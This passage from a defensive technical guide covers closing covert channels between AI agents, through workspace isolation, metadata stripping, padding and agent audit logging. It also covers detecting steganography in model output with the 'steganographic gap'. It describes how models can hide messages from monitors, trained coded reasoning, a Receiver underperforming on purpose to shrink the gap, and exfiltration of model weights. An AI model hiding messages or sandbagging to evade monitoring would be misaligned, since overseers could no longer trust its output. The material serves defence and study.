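If a feature leaks by design, the designer may be able to replace it. A bill for computing time, for example, reveals how much somebody used. Gligor suggests replacing billing with the same fixed limit for every user, or producing separate accounts for each security level, and considers both options practical. The upgraded directory was harder to fix because existing programs relied on the error message.

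Proctor and Neumann describe a way to avoid the file-lock channel. The reader takes no lock, so the writer learns nothing about the reader. After reading the file, the reader checks whether anyone may have changed it in the meantime, and if so reads it again. However, a program that reads a long file may never finish if the file changes often.

Delivery confirmations have a similar problem. Suppose an agent may send files to a more confidential agent but may not learn anything in return. An error when the recipient's folder is full would reveal something about the recipient. Without an error, the sender wouldn't know whether its files had arrived. Proctor and Neumann's solution is to reserve enough space for every possible delivery, but most of that space will usually be empty.

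### Adding noise

When a channel has to stay open, designers can make the receiver's observations less informative. Many operating systems number their processes consecutively, so a program that starts two processes can tell from the numbers whether any others started in between. Gligor estimates that this channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems of the time. If the system picks unused numbers at random instead, the rate can become negligible with almost no loss of performance.

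Random numbering needs a large range to draw from. It could also replace other consecutive numbers that a shared service assigns, such as document or ticket numbers, but people could then no longer tell from the numbers which document came first.

Adding background processes that change the shared attribute at random is a weaker remedy, and it slows the system down. It cuts the channel's bandwidth by at most about 75%, which isn't enough for a fast channel. The inode table channel in Secure Xenix would still carry about 12 bits per second, down from 47 but well above the Orange Book's 1 bit per second.

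Timing channels depend on clocks. Hu, of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, described a remedy called *fuzzy time*, which makes every clock a program can read inaccurate. Digital built it into its VAX security kernel, which ran separate virtual machines on one computer.

Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes a kernel that intercepts every event a program could use to measure time, such as the completion of a disk operation. The kernel delays these events until the next tick of a clock that ticks at random intervals, averaging 20 milliseconds. It also rounds the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second.

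Two programs could communicate through the memory bus at more than 1,000 bits per second without fuzzy time. Fuzzy time limited the receiver to about 50 readings per second and kept the sender from knowing when the receiver took them. In Digital's tests with fuzzy time on, the programs communicated at less than 10 bits per second.

Gligor gives the performance loss as 5–6% and considers fuzzy time practical. Gray points out that this figure covers processor use on benchmarks, not response time. Every disk request waits for one tick on its way out and another on its way back, which could noticeably slow a database. Fuzzy time may also be unacceptable for programs that need an accurate clock, such as those that control machinery.

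The figure for the remaining leak is uncertain too. Digital's team wrote programs to use the channel and measured how fast they sent data. Gray notes that this gives only a lower bound on the capacity, because somebody else might write faster programs. He tried to calculate the capacity and found the problem intractable. Trostle (1993) modelled a system with fuzzy time and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. Gray (1993), in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, adds that the capacity depends on assumptions about the environment. Even at 10 bits per second, a 64-bit key would leak in about six seconds.

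Gray proposed another remedy, *probabilistic partitioning*, whose effect is easier to calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, the machine randomly either lets the processors compete for the bus as usual or makes them take turns in fixed slots. The channel works only while they compete. Gray assumes that the receiver can distinguish 100 levels of load, so it can receive at most log2 100, or about 6.6, bits in each interval, which is 664 bits per second if the processors always compete.

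The channel's capacity falls almost in proportion to the time the processors spend competing for the bus, and it reaches zero if they never compete. To reduce it to 10 bits per second, they would have to take turns about 98.5% of the time. On a machine with four processors, a busy processor would then get only about a quarter of the bus, even if the others were idle. The remedy requires special hardware, and Gray did not test it on a real machine.

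### Delaying error messages

Deliberate delays are suited to slowing channels that depend on a resource running out. In these channels, the receiver learns from an error message that no memory or table entries are left. Such errors are rare in normal use, so designers can delay only the error. Most users will seldom notice, but anyone using the channel will encounter the delay repeatedly.

Process numbers are different because they count events. A program learns the count from successful operations, which all programs perform constantly, so a delay would slow them all down. Gligor therefore prefers random numbering for these channels and would add delays only if the range of numbers is too small.

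Delaying each failed attempt to open a file by about 2 seconds would slow the inode table channel to 1 bit per second, by Tsai and Gligor's simple formula. Without the delay, the channel takes 21.15 milliseconds per bit on average, and two of its four transitions involve such a failure.

But only one of the two signals now triggers the delay. The simple formula understates the rate in such cases, so it is unsafe for setting this kind of delay. For the same 2-second delay, Millen's equation gives about 2.5 bits per second. Getting down to 1 bit per second would require a delay of about 6.3 seconds.

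Designers also have to decide where to put the delay. Adding it to each operation separately lets them keep it as short as that operation allows, but requires more code. Some errors also don't identify the channel they belong to. In UNIX, for example, creating a file produces the same error whether the table of open files or the inode table is full.

A delay in a lower-level function that several operations share applies to all of them. It must be long enough for the fastest operation, so it delays the slower ones more than necessary. Gligor advises making delays adjustable, so that administrators can see how much each one slows the system and change it when they move to different hardware.

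### Giving each agent its own workspace

Many of these remedies are similar to measures that developers already use when running agents, though usually to prevent accidents or attacks rather than covert channels. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents use tools and memory, describes Codex-like cloud agents that run each task in its own sandbox, with a separate snapshot of the files and a separate resource quota, so that one run cannot contaminate another.

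A quota closes the channel through free disk space only if it reserves that space. If two agents may each use up to 80 gigabytes of a 100-gigabyte disk, either can still run out of space because of what the other has stored. Gligor's remedy is to set aside each party's maximum in advance, here perhaps 50 gigabytes each. The free space reported to an agent must also cover only its own share.

The administrator can also allow only named outputs to leave the workspace. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), a paper on overseeing coding agents, describes a sandbox where the agent can read the user's repository but cannot write to it. The agent works on its own copy, with fixed limits on processes, memory and processor time. The user then chooses which branches to accept, so temporary files and abandoned drafts stay in the sandbox. An accepted branch still includes commit messages and timestamps,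 which may need checking.

*Sandlock* (2026) offers a similar option for ordinary directories. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until someone applies or discards them.

Isolation can make an agent slower. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, gives the example of DARS-Agent, which explores several solutions to a problem. To return to an earlier point, it resets the whole container and repeats every action up to that point.

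Protection also varies between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven systems. OpenHands can isolate an agent's processes, files and network access, whereas OpenCode has permission rules but no sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most users of coding agents run them without a sandbox, though it describes the evidence as anecdotal.

The company that moved its accounts agent and press agent to one computer could close the channels between them as follows.

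| What the press agent can observe | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts folder and its modification time | Put each agent's folder inside a parent folder that the other agent cannot open | Very little |
| Free space on the shared disk | Give each agent a separate volume of fixed size | One agent may run out of space while the other has plenty |
| The numbers of new processes | Run each agent in a container with its own process numbering | Some setup and maintenance |
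| How busy the processor and disk are | Run the agents at different times on a fixed schedule | Each agent has to wait for its turn, even if the computer is idle |

If the agents have to work at the same time and the computer's load could reveal something important, the company should go back to separate machines. These must not share a busy physical disk or processor, as two virtual machines might.

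### Rewriting metadata on export

Files can carry metadata out of a workspace. Software developers have worked on removing such metadata because details such as the build time make compiled programs differ even when the source code is the same. The Reproducible Builds project aims for anyone who compiles the same source code to get exactly the same result, so that people can check whether a published program matches its source.

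Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* explains how to avoid this in archives, which bundle many files into one. The main steps for the common tar format are:

- Give every file the same preset modification time.
- Sort the files by name, because the file system may otherwise return them in a different order each time.
- Record the owner and group as 0 instead of using real account names or numbers.
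- Leave out the time of last access and the time when the file's status last changed.
- Set permissions by a fixed rule.

Release archives from the compiler project LLVM leaked the user name of the person who had packaged them and the process number of the packaging program. A developer proposed building most of the archives directly from the version-control system and using Reproducible Builds' settings for the rest.

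Some recipes for reproducible archives keep information that a confidential export should remove. One tar option replaces only times later than a chosen date and leaves earlier ones unchanged. A recipe in GNU's tar manual gives each source file the time of its latest recorded change, which is useful to programmers but also shows the recipient when someone last worked on each file. Giving all files a single fixed time is safer, and the sender can keep the real dates in the original copy.

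Metadata inside the files is harder to remove. The tool strip-nondeterminism deletes timestamps from several file types, but ArchWiki recommends it only as a last resort because it misses some other details. Office documents may also contain the author's name and editing times. The reviewer in the example could avoid most of this metadata by exporting the approved sales figures as a plain text table.

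These steps don't change the names, sizes or number of the files. The reviewer can fix those by using the same file name and table layout every quarter. The guides don't estimate how much information could still get through, because their purpose is identical results rather than secrecy.

### Batching, padding and fixed formats

The AgenticOS design by Zhao and colleagues, published in June 2026, includes measures for everything an agent sends out. They expect some channels to remain even after the system takes away the agent's direct access to files and networks. The agent could still convey information by when it makes a request, how long its output is, whether it makes the request at all, and which of several acceptable wordings it chooses. They propose four measures:

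- **Batching:** the system collects requests and sends them on in fixed time windows.
- **Padding:** a gateway sends output in blocks of a fixed size and fills any unused space with random data.
- **Fixed formats:** for highly sensitive work, output has to follow a template or use values from a set list.
- **Rate limits:** the system restricts how much the agent can send in a given time.

Zhao and colleagues present a conceptual design and report no measurements, so nobody knows how much these defenses would reduce the channels. Padding, for example, hides the exact length of a message but not the number of blocks, so a message that can have anywhere from 1 to 16 blocks can still carry up to 4 bits in its length. Making every message the same length would prevent this, but short messages would then take up as much space as the longest.

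Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the design's fixed time windows may also make the system slower to respond. Existing software would need changes to run inside the agent's environment, because the design removes the usual operations for opening files and starting programs.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tests a filter, made by Metere's own company, for agents' outgoing messages. Fifteen programs hid information in text, images or sound, and the tests compared what they had hidden with what a receiver could recover. The filter reduced the recoverable information to zero on every channel except one in images. It could not close that channel without ruining the picture, so it limited the channel to a stated maximum.

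These results, like those from Digital's tests of fuzzy time, apply only to the programs tested. Metere also accepts that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

Metere separates changes that lose nothing from those that might alter a message. The filter makes the harmless changes from the first day. The others start in a mode that only records what they would do, so the company can see the effect on ordinary messages before switching them on. For timing, he compares random delays, which only reduce the channel by an amount that depends on their length, with sending messages at a constant rate, which closes it.

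Fixed formats limit the flexibility that people use agents for. An agent that can only fill in a form may be no better than an ordinary program, which is a serious problem if its job is to write prose. Zhao and colleagues suggest templates only for highly sensitive work.

However, the output needs a fixed format only where it crosses the boundary. The accounts agent can work however it likes in its own workspace and explain its results freely to the reviewer, who is allowed to see everything. Only the approved figures go to the press agent, and these suit a table with fixed rows anyway. The press agent can write freely because it has not seen the rest of the accounts.

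A fixed format also lets the reviewer calculate the maximum amount of information a message can carry. A form with ten fields and four permitted answers for each can carry at most 20 bits, including its intended content. That could still be enough to reveal a short secret, so someone has to check that the answers are justified.

Some agents have to read confidential files and also write free text to outsiders. Limiting them to a template would prevent much of their useful work, so the company has to rely on checking the text or withholding the most sensitive files.

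### Measuring again after the change

A reviewer may estimate a channel's original rate from engineering figures, but Gligor says that testing a remedy always requires taking measurements after the remedy is in place. The Orange Book required developers to document such tests from class B2 upwards. Tests can also confirm that a potential channel is real, and help administrators choose the length of an adjustable delay.

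Test conditions have to be the same before and after the change. Gligor's guide calls for a record of the speed of the processor, memory and disk, the size of the memory, whether caches are in use, and how the system was set up at the start. A computer with less memory may appear slower because it has to move more data to and from the disk. The time to switch between processes varies so much that Gligor suggests measuring it perhaps a hundred thousand times and using the smallest value. For an agent, the record should also include the versions of the harness and sandbox and all their settings.

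A companion guide from the National Computer Security Center includes a sample test plan for the upgraded directory channel. The plan has sections on the test conditions, the test data, what the test covers, the test programs and the results. A reviewer could use the same headings in a test plan for an agent's workspace.

The right test depends on the remedy. If the company has separated its two agents, the replay test for noninterference can show whether the accounts agent's recorded activity still has any effect visible from the press agent's account. Running this test before the repair is also worthwhile, because a clean result afterwards means little if the test missed the known channels beforehand.

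Metadata is easier to test. The reviewer can export the same contents twice, on different days and from different user accounts, and compare the two archives byte by byte. Any difference is information that the export should have removed.

If a channel has been slowed but not closed, the reviewer has to measure its rate again. A test program shows only how fast that program could use the channel, so the report should call the result the highest rate observed, not an upper limit. An upper limit has to come from a calculation such as Millen's.

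The reviewer should also check that the agents can still do their work, and measure how long people wait for results and how much the system can process. Gligor notes that design changes can close old channels but create new ones, so the shared resource matrix needs updating too. The company should repeat the tests whenever it updates the harness or moves the agents to a faster computer, since a channel that was slow enough on the old machine may exceed the limit on the new one.

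## What logs can and cannot show

When a channel must stay open, the reviewer depends on logs to see whether anyone uses it. Gligor treats auditing as a deterrent, but an agent that leaks by mistake or follows planted instructions may not be deterred. For agents, logs are therefore mainly useful for finding out what happened.

### A log has readers too

A log is evidence of what an agent did, but the agent's actions also shape what it contains, and others read it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes how developers and auditors use logs to find faults, check compliance and investigate incidents, and how the harness may use them to change how the agent works. For example, after a failed tool call, the harness can save a note in the agent's memory. Text that reaches the log in one session can then influence a later one.

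Other agents may also read a log directly, as some did with the shared message log in the study by Destefanis and Aste. If the accounts agent and the press agent wrote to one log that both could read, separating their folders would do little to stop information passing between them.

Summaries of a log can also reveal information. Anthropic lets companies export running counts of Claude Code's tokens, cost, sessions and lines of code. These figures resemble the bill in Lampson's example. Someone who sees only the accounts agent's daily cost can tell when it is unusually busy, which may suggest a problem with the quarterly results.

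### What an audit trail should reveal

An audit trail is a chronological record that lets someone reconstruct what happened on a system. According to Gligor, a trail for covert channels should let an auditor identify each use of a channel, or at least the type of channel, along with the sender and receiver. Users must not be able to avoid detection, and the audit should not flag ordinary work as a leak.

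False alarms are a serious problem because agents perform so many operations. Suppose a company runs 200 sessions a day with 500 file operations each. A rule that flags one in every thousand innocent operations would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and a real leak could easily go unnoticed among them.

The shared resource matrix lists the operations that change or observe each attribute, so it can help determine what to record. Gligor writes that recording every such operation and the attribute involved is, in principle, both necessary and sufficient for auditing the channel. These operations include observations, such as reading a file or listing a folder, which many logs omit because they change nothing important.

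### Why channel use is hard to recognise

The audit records of the time listed the process, the file or other object, their security levels, the type of operation and whether it succeeded. They had no field for the attribute that might have carried the information. For instance, a record could show that a program had created a file, but not that doing so had used up the last free entry in a system table.

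Errors are sometimes easier to interpret than successes. If a particular error occurs only when a certain table is full, an auditor who sees it in the log knows that the program has learned that the table was full. A successful operation may have changed a shared attribute, observed it or done neither, depending on the state of the system. Several channels may also use the same operation, so the auditor cannot always tell which channel a log entry concerns.

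It can also be unclear who sent the information and who received it. With Anthropic's reference version of its memory tool, an agent that creates a file learns that the name was free and changes what the next agent will find when it tries the same name. One log entry covers both effects, so it doesn't show whether the agent was sending information or receiving it.

Even with a complete audit trail, an auditor generally can't tell what leaked, since the sender may have encrypted it. Gligor adds that an auditor usually can't distinguish real information from noise. The only exception is an unbroken series of identical signals, which carries no information.

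Once auditors have established that someone used a channel, they can estimate its speed. If it carried at most 0.5 bits per second for ten minutes, no more than 300 bits can have leaked, but that is enough for a 256-bit access key. The company should then replace any key the sender could read, because it cannot show that the key stayed secret.

Some timing channels are impractical to audit. When programs compete for the memory bus, for example, the relevant events are individual memory accesses, which are too numerous to log. The Orange Book allowed for channels that audits cannot detect, but from class B2 upwards it required designers to document the rates of any known storage channels that audits would miss. A report on an agent could include a similar list, so that nobody takes an uneventful log as evidence about channels it doesn't cover.

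### Tests of auditing on real systems

In *Auditing the use of covert storage channels in secure systems*, Shieh and Gligor (1990) argued that a system could satisfy the Orange Book's audit requirement and still miss many uses of covert channels. They built an audit tool for Secure Xenix and reported that it detected all use of storage channels without false alarms. Shieh and Gligor (1996) later described such a system as having a mechanism that collects more detailed records and a tool that analyses them; better analysis of ordinary records would not have been enough.

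This result shows that auditing can work on a system whose designers have studied its channels and changed what it records accordingly. It doesn't cover timing channels. A tool of this kind can look only for channels that somebody has already identified, so it will probably miss any that the original search missed.

In his 1995 thesis, DeJong asked whether security administrators could detect covert channels with the tools they already had. He studied Trusted Solaris 1.1, a class B1 system, for which the Orange Book didn't require covert-channel analysis. He wrote programs that used the storage channels he had identified, then checked whether the audit trails revealed the activity.

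The thesis's abstract doesn't include what the audit trails revealed, so the thesis is useful here mainly as a model for a test. Any result would apply to one version of one product, its audit settings and the programs DeJong wrote. It would be weak evidence about an ordinary Linux machine, where an agent's commands may run under the same account as the user's other programs.

Audit settings can greatly affect what logs record. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Audit Administration*, a manual for a later version, explains that auditing was on by default but covered only events that the system could not attribute to a user, plus logins and logouts by root, the system's most powerful account. Administrators who wanted a record of ordinary users' file operations had to select those events themselves.

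A covert channel may leave no signs for an administrator to look for, even with good tools. Sun once patched a covert channel in Solaris 8, 9 and 10. Its notice, which Oracle now publishes, said there were "no predictable symptoms" to show that anyone had used the channel.

A company can test its own logs in a similar way to DeJong. A tester runs a harmless program that uses a known channel during some sessions but not others. A reviewer then tries to identify the sessions that used the channel from the logs, without knowing how many there were. Ordinary sessions matter because a reviewer who flagged everything would find every leak but also raise many false alarms.

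### Transcripts, tool-call logs and system records

Three kinds of record are commonly available for an agent. A transcript contains the conversation and the agent's tool calls. A tool-call log is more structured, and the harness can send it to another computer. Operating-system records show what programs did, whether or not the harness detected it.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Claude Code describes how to export this activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Log events cover each prompt, model request, request error and tool result. A beta feature also links these events into traces, which show the steps in a single interaction.

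According to Last9's *Claude Code* page, a tool-result event includes the tool's name, how long it took and whether it succeeded, and can include the text of a shell command. A separate event records whether a requested tool call was accepted or rejected, and the source of that decision. All events from one prompt share an identifier, so an auditor can put them in order.

These logs are less detailed by default. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that companies have to switch on Claude Code's telemetry, and that it leaves out the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls unless they turn these on too. Without the arguments, which might include the path of a file the agent opened, an auditor may know that the agent read something but not what. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, includes full details automatically once an administrator sets up monitoring.

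Events can also go missing. If Claude Code cannot deliver its telemetry, it drops the data and keeps working, and by default it doesn't report the problem. Anthropic advises users to check that events are arriving and offers a setting that displays delivery errors. According to Niemi, each event includes a sequence number, so a company could also look for gaps in the numbering.

A tool-call log can be incomplete even if every event arrives. Destefanis and Aste's record, for example, left out files that agents accessed through the shell. In ten runs, an agent created the finished program with a shell command, so the record didn't show anyone writing it. Destefanis and Aste estimate that this affected about 0.6% of runs.

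That estimate covers only writes missing from the log, which are relatively easy to find because the file exists afterwards. A read missing from the log usually leaves nothing to compare the log with. In their later experiment, the log therefore showed only that no agent had used the file tools to open the real hidden tests, and could not rule out access through the shell.

Recording the shell command narrows this gap but does not close it. A command may start a script that opens a thousand files, and the log will contain only the command. *Agent-Warden* (2026) makes the same point about scripts, compiled programs and any programs they start, and recommends also keeping kernel-level records. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must go through it to open a file.

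*AgentSight* (2025) observes that kernel records, by contrast, cover system activity thoroughly but don't show what the agent was trying to do. The table compares the three kinds of record.

| Record | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The conversation, the tool calls and the results the agent received | What a program did after the agent started it, and entries that someone later changed or deleted |
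| Exported tool-call log | Each tool's name, duration and success, plus its arguments if the company switches them on | File operations inside a shell command, and events lost during export |
| Operating-system records | Which process performed which operation on which file, if the administrator selects those events | The agent's task and stated reasons, and often the attribute that carried the information |

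Newer tools try to connect these records. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that captures an agent's exchanges with its language model and gives each one a label inside the kernel. The label follows the resulting activity across processes and attaches to files and network connections. If an agent writes a script that runs the next day, an auditor can trace the script's actions back to the exchange that produced the script. Earlier tools, including AgentSight, could lose this connection when an action was delayed or came from an unrelated process.

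The labels slowed the system by less than 8% on average. In case studies, Bao and colleagues traced attacks that persisted across processes back to their origin. However, knowing which exchange caused a file operation doesn't show whether the operation was innocent.

Auditors also need to know the rules in force when an event occurred, because these determine whether a flow was forbidden. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of agent logging, compares approaches by five kinds of information, including permissions. It also distinguishes records of individual tool calls from records of communication between agents. Communication through files may be recorded only as tool calls, with one agent's write and another's read shown as unrelated events. Destefanis and Aste avoided this problem by linking both events to the same file.

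### Designing a log that others can safely read

The most important choice is where to keep the log. Li and colleagues found that some coding agents write their transcripts to files that the agent's own tools can modify. Sending each event to a separate computer as it happens protects the earlier entries, as long as the agent has no account there that can change them. The agent should also be unable to change the logging settings.

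Trusted Solaris let administrators put audit records on separate disk partitions and combine the records of many workstations into one trail. On a machine that runs agents, a separate partition also keeps other files from using up the log's space and stops a growing log from changing the free space that agents can see in their workspaces.

Logs also need protection from the text written to them. *CWE-117*, an entry in MITRE's public list of common software weaknesses, describes programs that put outside text into a log without neutralising characters that have a special meaning there. For example, a line break may mark the end of an entry. If the program copies a line break from the outside text unchanged, the text after it may look like a separate entry that the program wrote.

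GCVE's *CWE-117* page describes a case from 2020 in which applications generated with one version of generator-jhipster-kotlin, a development tool, logged invalid password reset requests. Each entry included the email address from the request. Anyone could submit a request, so an attacker could use the address field to forge log entries. Agent logs need protection from the same attack, because file names, commands and error messages may contain text that the agent or an outsider chose.

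The usual remedy for log injection is escaping, which replaces special characters with harmless codes so that they appear as ordinary text. CIRCL's *CWE-117* page also recommends accepting only input that matches a strict specification, including its type, length and permitted values, and rejecting or converting anything else.

In a log with fixed fields, the harness can fill in the time, tool name and outcome itself, choosing from a set list where possible, and put the agent's text in a separate field with a maximum length. Escaping keeps that text from being mistaken for another entry, but it doesn't reduce what the text can communicate. Only a shorter limit or a set list of values does that, and both make the log less useful for finding faults.

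Keeping two logs may therefore be better. A detailed one can include prompts, commands and error messages for the few people who investigate problems. A shorter one, with fixed fields and no text from the agent, can serve everybody else. The company still has to decide who may see the shorter log, since the number and timing of its entries reveal how active the agent is. Anyone who shouldn't know this should also be unable to list the files in the log's folder, because they could infer much the same from the log's size.

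Detailed logs need especially strict access rules because they may contain secrets. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page describes a flaw in Sentry, an error-tracking program. Some versions from 2024 wrote login credentials to their logs, and anyone who could read those logs could have used the credentials to sign in with full administrative rights. A later version fixed the flaw.

In the example company, each agent's harness sends its detailed log to a separate machine that only the reviewer can read. Neither agent can open the other's log or its own past entries. The reviewer was already allowed to see both agents' work, so the detailed logs create no new forbidden flow as long as they stay on that machine. If the press team wants to know what its agent costs, the reviewer can send a monthly total for that agent alone.

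## Checking written text for hidden messages

Suppose the reviewer saves time by letting the accounts agent draft the commentary that accompanies the approved figures. The reviewer checks every sentence against the figures, then sends the commentary to the press agent. The commentary may still convey more than the reviewer noticed, because a writer can express the same facts in many acceptable ways and the choice between them may carry information. An administrator can give every exported file the same timestamp without losing anything the recipient needs, but can't standardize the text of reports in this way.

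Other kinds of content leave their makers similar freedom. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* gives the example of a mapmaker who works from a more detailed map and must decide which bends of a coastline to keep. Programmers also make many choices that don't affect what a program does. IBM once used traces of such choices in court as evidence that others had copied its software.

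### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) gives the standard description of this situation. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They may exchange messages, but the warden reads them all and will put both prisoners in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted, so they have to hide their plan in messages that look innocent.

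According to Anderson, Simmons was really working on nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were supposed to report the number of missiles but not their locations. Each country therefore had to study how the other's equipment might hide forbidden information in a permitted report.

A passive warden only reads the messages and decides whether to let them through, whereas an active warden also changes them. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens who sometimes reworded telegrams. After one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

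The reviewer of an agent's text can likewise try to detect hidden messages, or rewrite the text in the hope of destroying them.

### Comparing a text with ordinary writing

Under the classical definition, steganography is secure if a warden without the prisoners' secret key cannot tell texts that contain hidden messages from ordinary texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this definition.

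The information-theoretic version measures the difference between two probability distributions. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary writer produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a writer with a hidden message produces it. The difference is their relative entropy, summed over all possible texts:

D = Σ Q(x) × log2 (Q(x) / P(x))

D is zero only if hiding messages leaves the probability of every text unchanged. In that case, the warden cannot detect hidden messages by examining the text, even with unlimited computing power. The complexity-theoretic version requires only that no practical program can distinguish texts with hidden messages from texts without them noticeably better than by guessing.

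If the distributions differ, a warden who sees more text is more likely to notice. Anderson explains that a longer record gives the warden a more accurate picture of ordinary writing, which lowers the rate at which the prisoners can safely hide information. But Yan and colleagues list four methods for language models that keep D at zero, and a longer record doesn't help against those. Their survey covers 148 ways of hiding messages in text and 60 ways of detecting them, but only five of the detection methods are suitable for large language models.

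The classical test also assumes that the warden knows what ordinary writing looks like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. It cites research finding that capable models can hide content in ordinary-looking text. To collect a trustworthy sample of normal output, an auditor would first have to exclude texts with hidden messages, but the test is needed to find those texts. Output from another model is a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies considerably with the model and its training. The same problem applies to an agent's reports.

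Some researchers ask a second language model whether a text looks suspicious. That model may flag strange wording that is a harmless result of training, or miss a hidden message because the text looks normal.

Even a trustworthy sample of clean text may not be enough to detect hidden messages. For *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) generated clean responses with two open models, made versions with hidden messages, and trained a detector on both. Its F1 score, which combines the share of messages caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.89 out of 1. However, three quarters of the test texts contained hidden messages, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.86. When set to raise few false alarms, the detector flagged 1 of 104 messages hidden in word choice and 1 of 104 clean responses, so it was no better than chance at finding such messages.

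### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what readers can do with a text, instead of how unusual it looks. People hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should help its intended reader do something. An auditor sets the same task for this reader (the Receiver) and for a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code (the Sentinel). Each does the task with and without the text, and the auditor compares how much the text helps each.

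Let U be the best average score that a reader can achieve on the task, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. The information that each reader can use is the improvement in that score:

I(Receiver) = U(Receiver with the text) − U(Receiver without it)

I(Sentinel) = U(Sentinel with the text) − U(Sentinel without it)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements:

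Gap = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by I(Receiver). If the gap and I(Receiver) are both positive, the normalised gap is the share of the Receiver's benefit that the Sentinel cannot obtain.

In an invented example, an auditor suspects that the accounts agent's commentary tells the press agent about unpublished results. The auditor asks the press agent and a Sentinel yes-or-no questions about those results. Without the commentary, both get 50% right by guessing. With it, the press agent gets 80% right and the Sentinel 62%. Their gains are 30 and 12 points, so the gap is 18 points and the normalised gap is 18/30, or 0.6. The Sentinel's 12 points come from information that any similar reader could find in the commentary, while the other 18 come from information available only to the press agent.

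This measure doesn't require a sample of ordinary writing, and it can in principle detect messages that leave the statistics of the text unchanged. Because it depends on how useful a message is rather than how long, one decisive bit can produce a large gap. This makes the measure relevant to Schroeder de Witt's concern about short but harmful leaks.

The auditor must be able to give both readers the same text and score their answers without letting them act on it in the real world. The hidden message must also affect the Receiver's answers during the test. If the Receiver would use the information only months later, in circumstances the test doesn't reproduce, the gap may be zero. The test therefore suits text that passes between two agents, or from an agent to its own later sessions, but not text meant for an outside investor who reads the company's press releases.

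### Experiments with the gap

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on hidden content they had planted or trained models to produce, so they knew what it should detect. In one experiment, a Qwen model received its own reasoning in plain text, while the Sentinel received a version with some of the words in cipher. When the Sentinel was an identical model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0, with all the words readable, to 1, with none readable.

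Another experiment used models trained to reason about coin flips in private code words. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Receiver knew all the code words and the Sentinel knew none. It fell to 0.29 when the Sentinel knew half of them, and to about zero when the Receiver and the Sentinel were the same model.

In a further experiment with summaries of loan applications, the researchers trained models to signal each applicant's nationality in one of six ways, and arranged the data so that nationality determined the correct decision. A reader who relied on the applicant's finances could get only about 70% of the decisions right. The Receiver got all of them right with every signal, whereas the Sentinel got between 48% and 74%, leaving gaps of 27 to 52 points.

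The largest of these gaps arose partly because the Sentinel had learned from summaries in a different style and so did badly on the new ones. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. A positive gap can therefore mean that the Sentinel is a poor match for the Receiver, and it doesn't show that anyone meant to hide anything. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several Sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a hidden message.

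The measure can also help reduce hidden content. When the Sentinel had more time to reason about the coin-flip texts, it worked out the code words more often, which narrowed the gap. The researchers then trained a small model to rewrite the texts to shrink the gap without changing the Receiver's answers. Its rewrites nearly eliminated the gap by making the content readable to the Sentinel. Such rewriting exposes a message to the reviewer but doesn't stop it from reaching the recipient.

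#### The choice of reader and task

A Sentinel that is weaker than the Receiver can produce a negative gap, because any help in the text benefits it more. The gap may also depend on how closely the models are related. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write in cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because related models share tendencies that help them read each other's text. If the accounts agent and the press agent run on the same model, a Sentinel from that model might understand their hidden messages too, and the gap would disappear. An auditor could guard against this by including Sentinels from other developers.

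The choice of task matters just as much. In one test, the cipher changed words but left numbers alone. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve a problem, since the numbers were enough for that. It rose sharply when the task was to say whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. Similarly, an auditor who asks about profits could miss a hidden message about a merger. Anwar and colleagues recommend using a set of tasks that covers the main threats.

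The gap also leaves out information that any capable reader can use. In a separate loan experiment, a model learned to write positively about applicants of one nationality and negatively about those of another. Receiver and Sentinel both predicted 88% of the loan decisions correctly, so there was no positive gap and, by the paper's definition, no steganography. But a company that wants to keep the information secret still has a leak, so someone also has to look for open disclosures.

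The results also depend on both readers performing as well as they can. Prompts may fail to bring out a model's full ability, and a Receiver that deliberately performed badly would make the gap look smaller. Anwar and colleagues think deliberate underperformance would be harder to hide here than in ordinary tests, because the Receiver would have to match the ability of a Sentinel it may not know.

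### Re-running the model

Whoever runs a model can also obtain the missing standard of comparison by calculating what the model should have written. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach to counter an attacker who has taken over a server that runs a language model and wants to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The attacker cannot upload the weights directly, so he hides them in the responses the server sends to users.

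A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server's software chooses one using random numbers. Those numbers are generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who repeats the process with the same model, settings, prompt and seed should get the same text.

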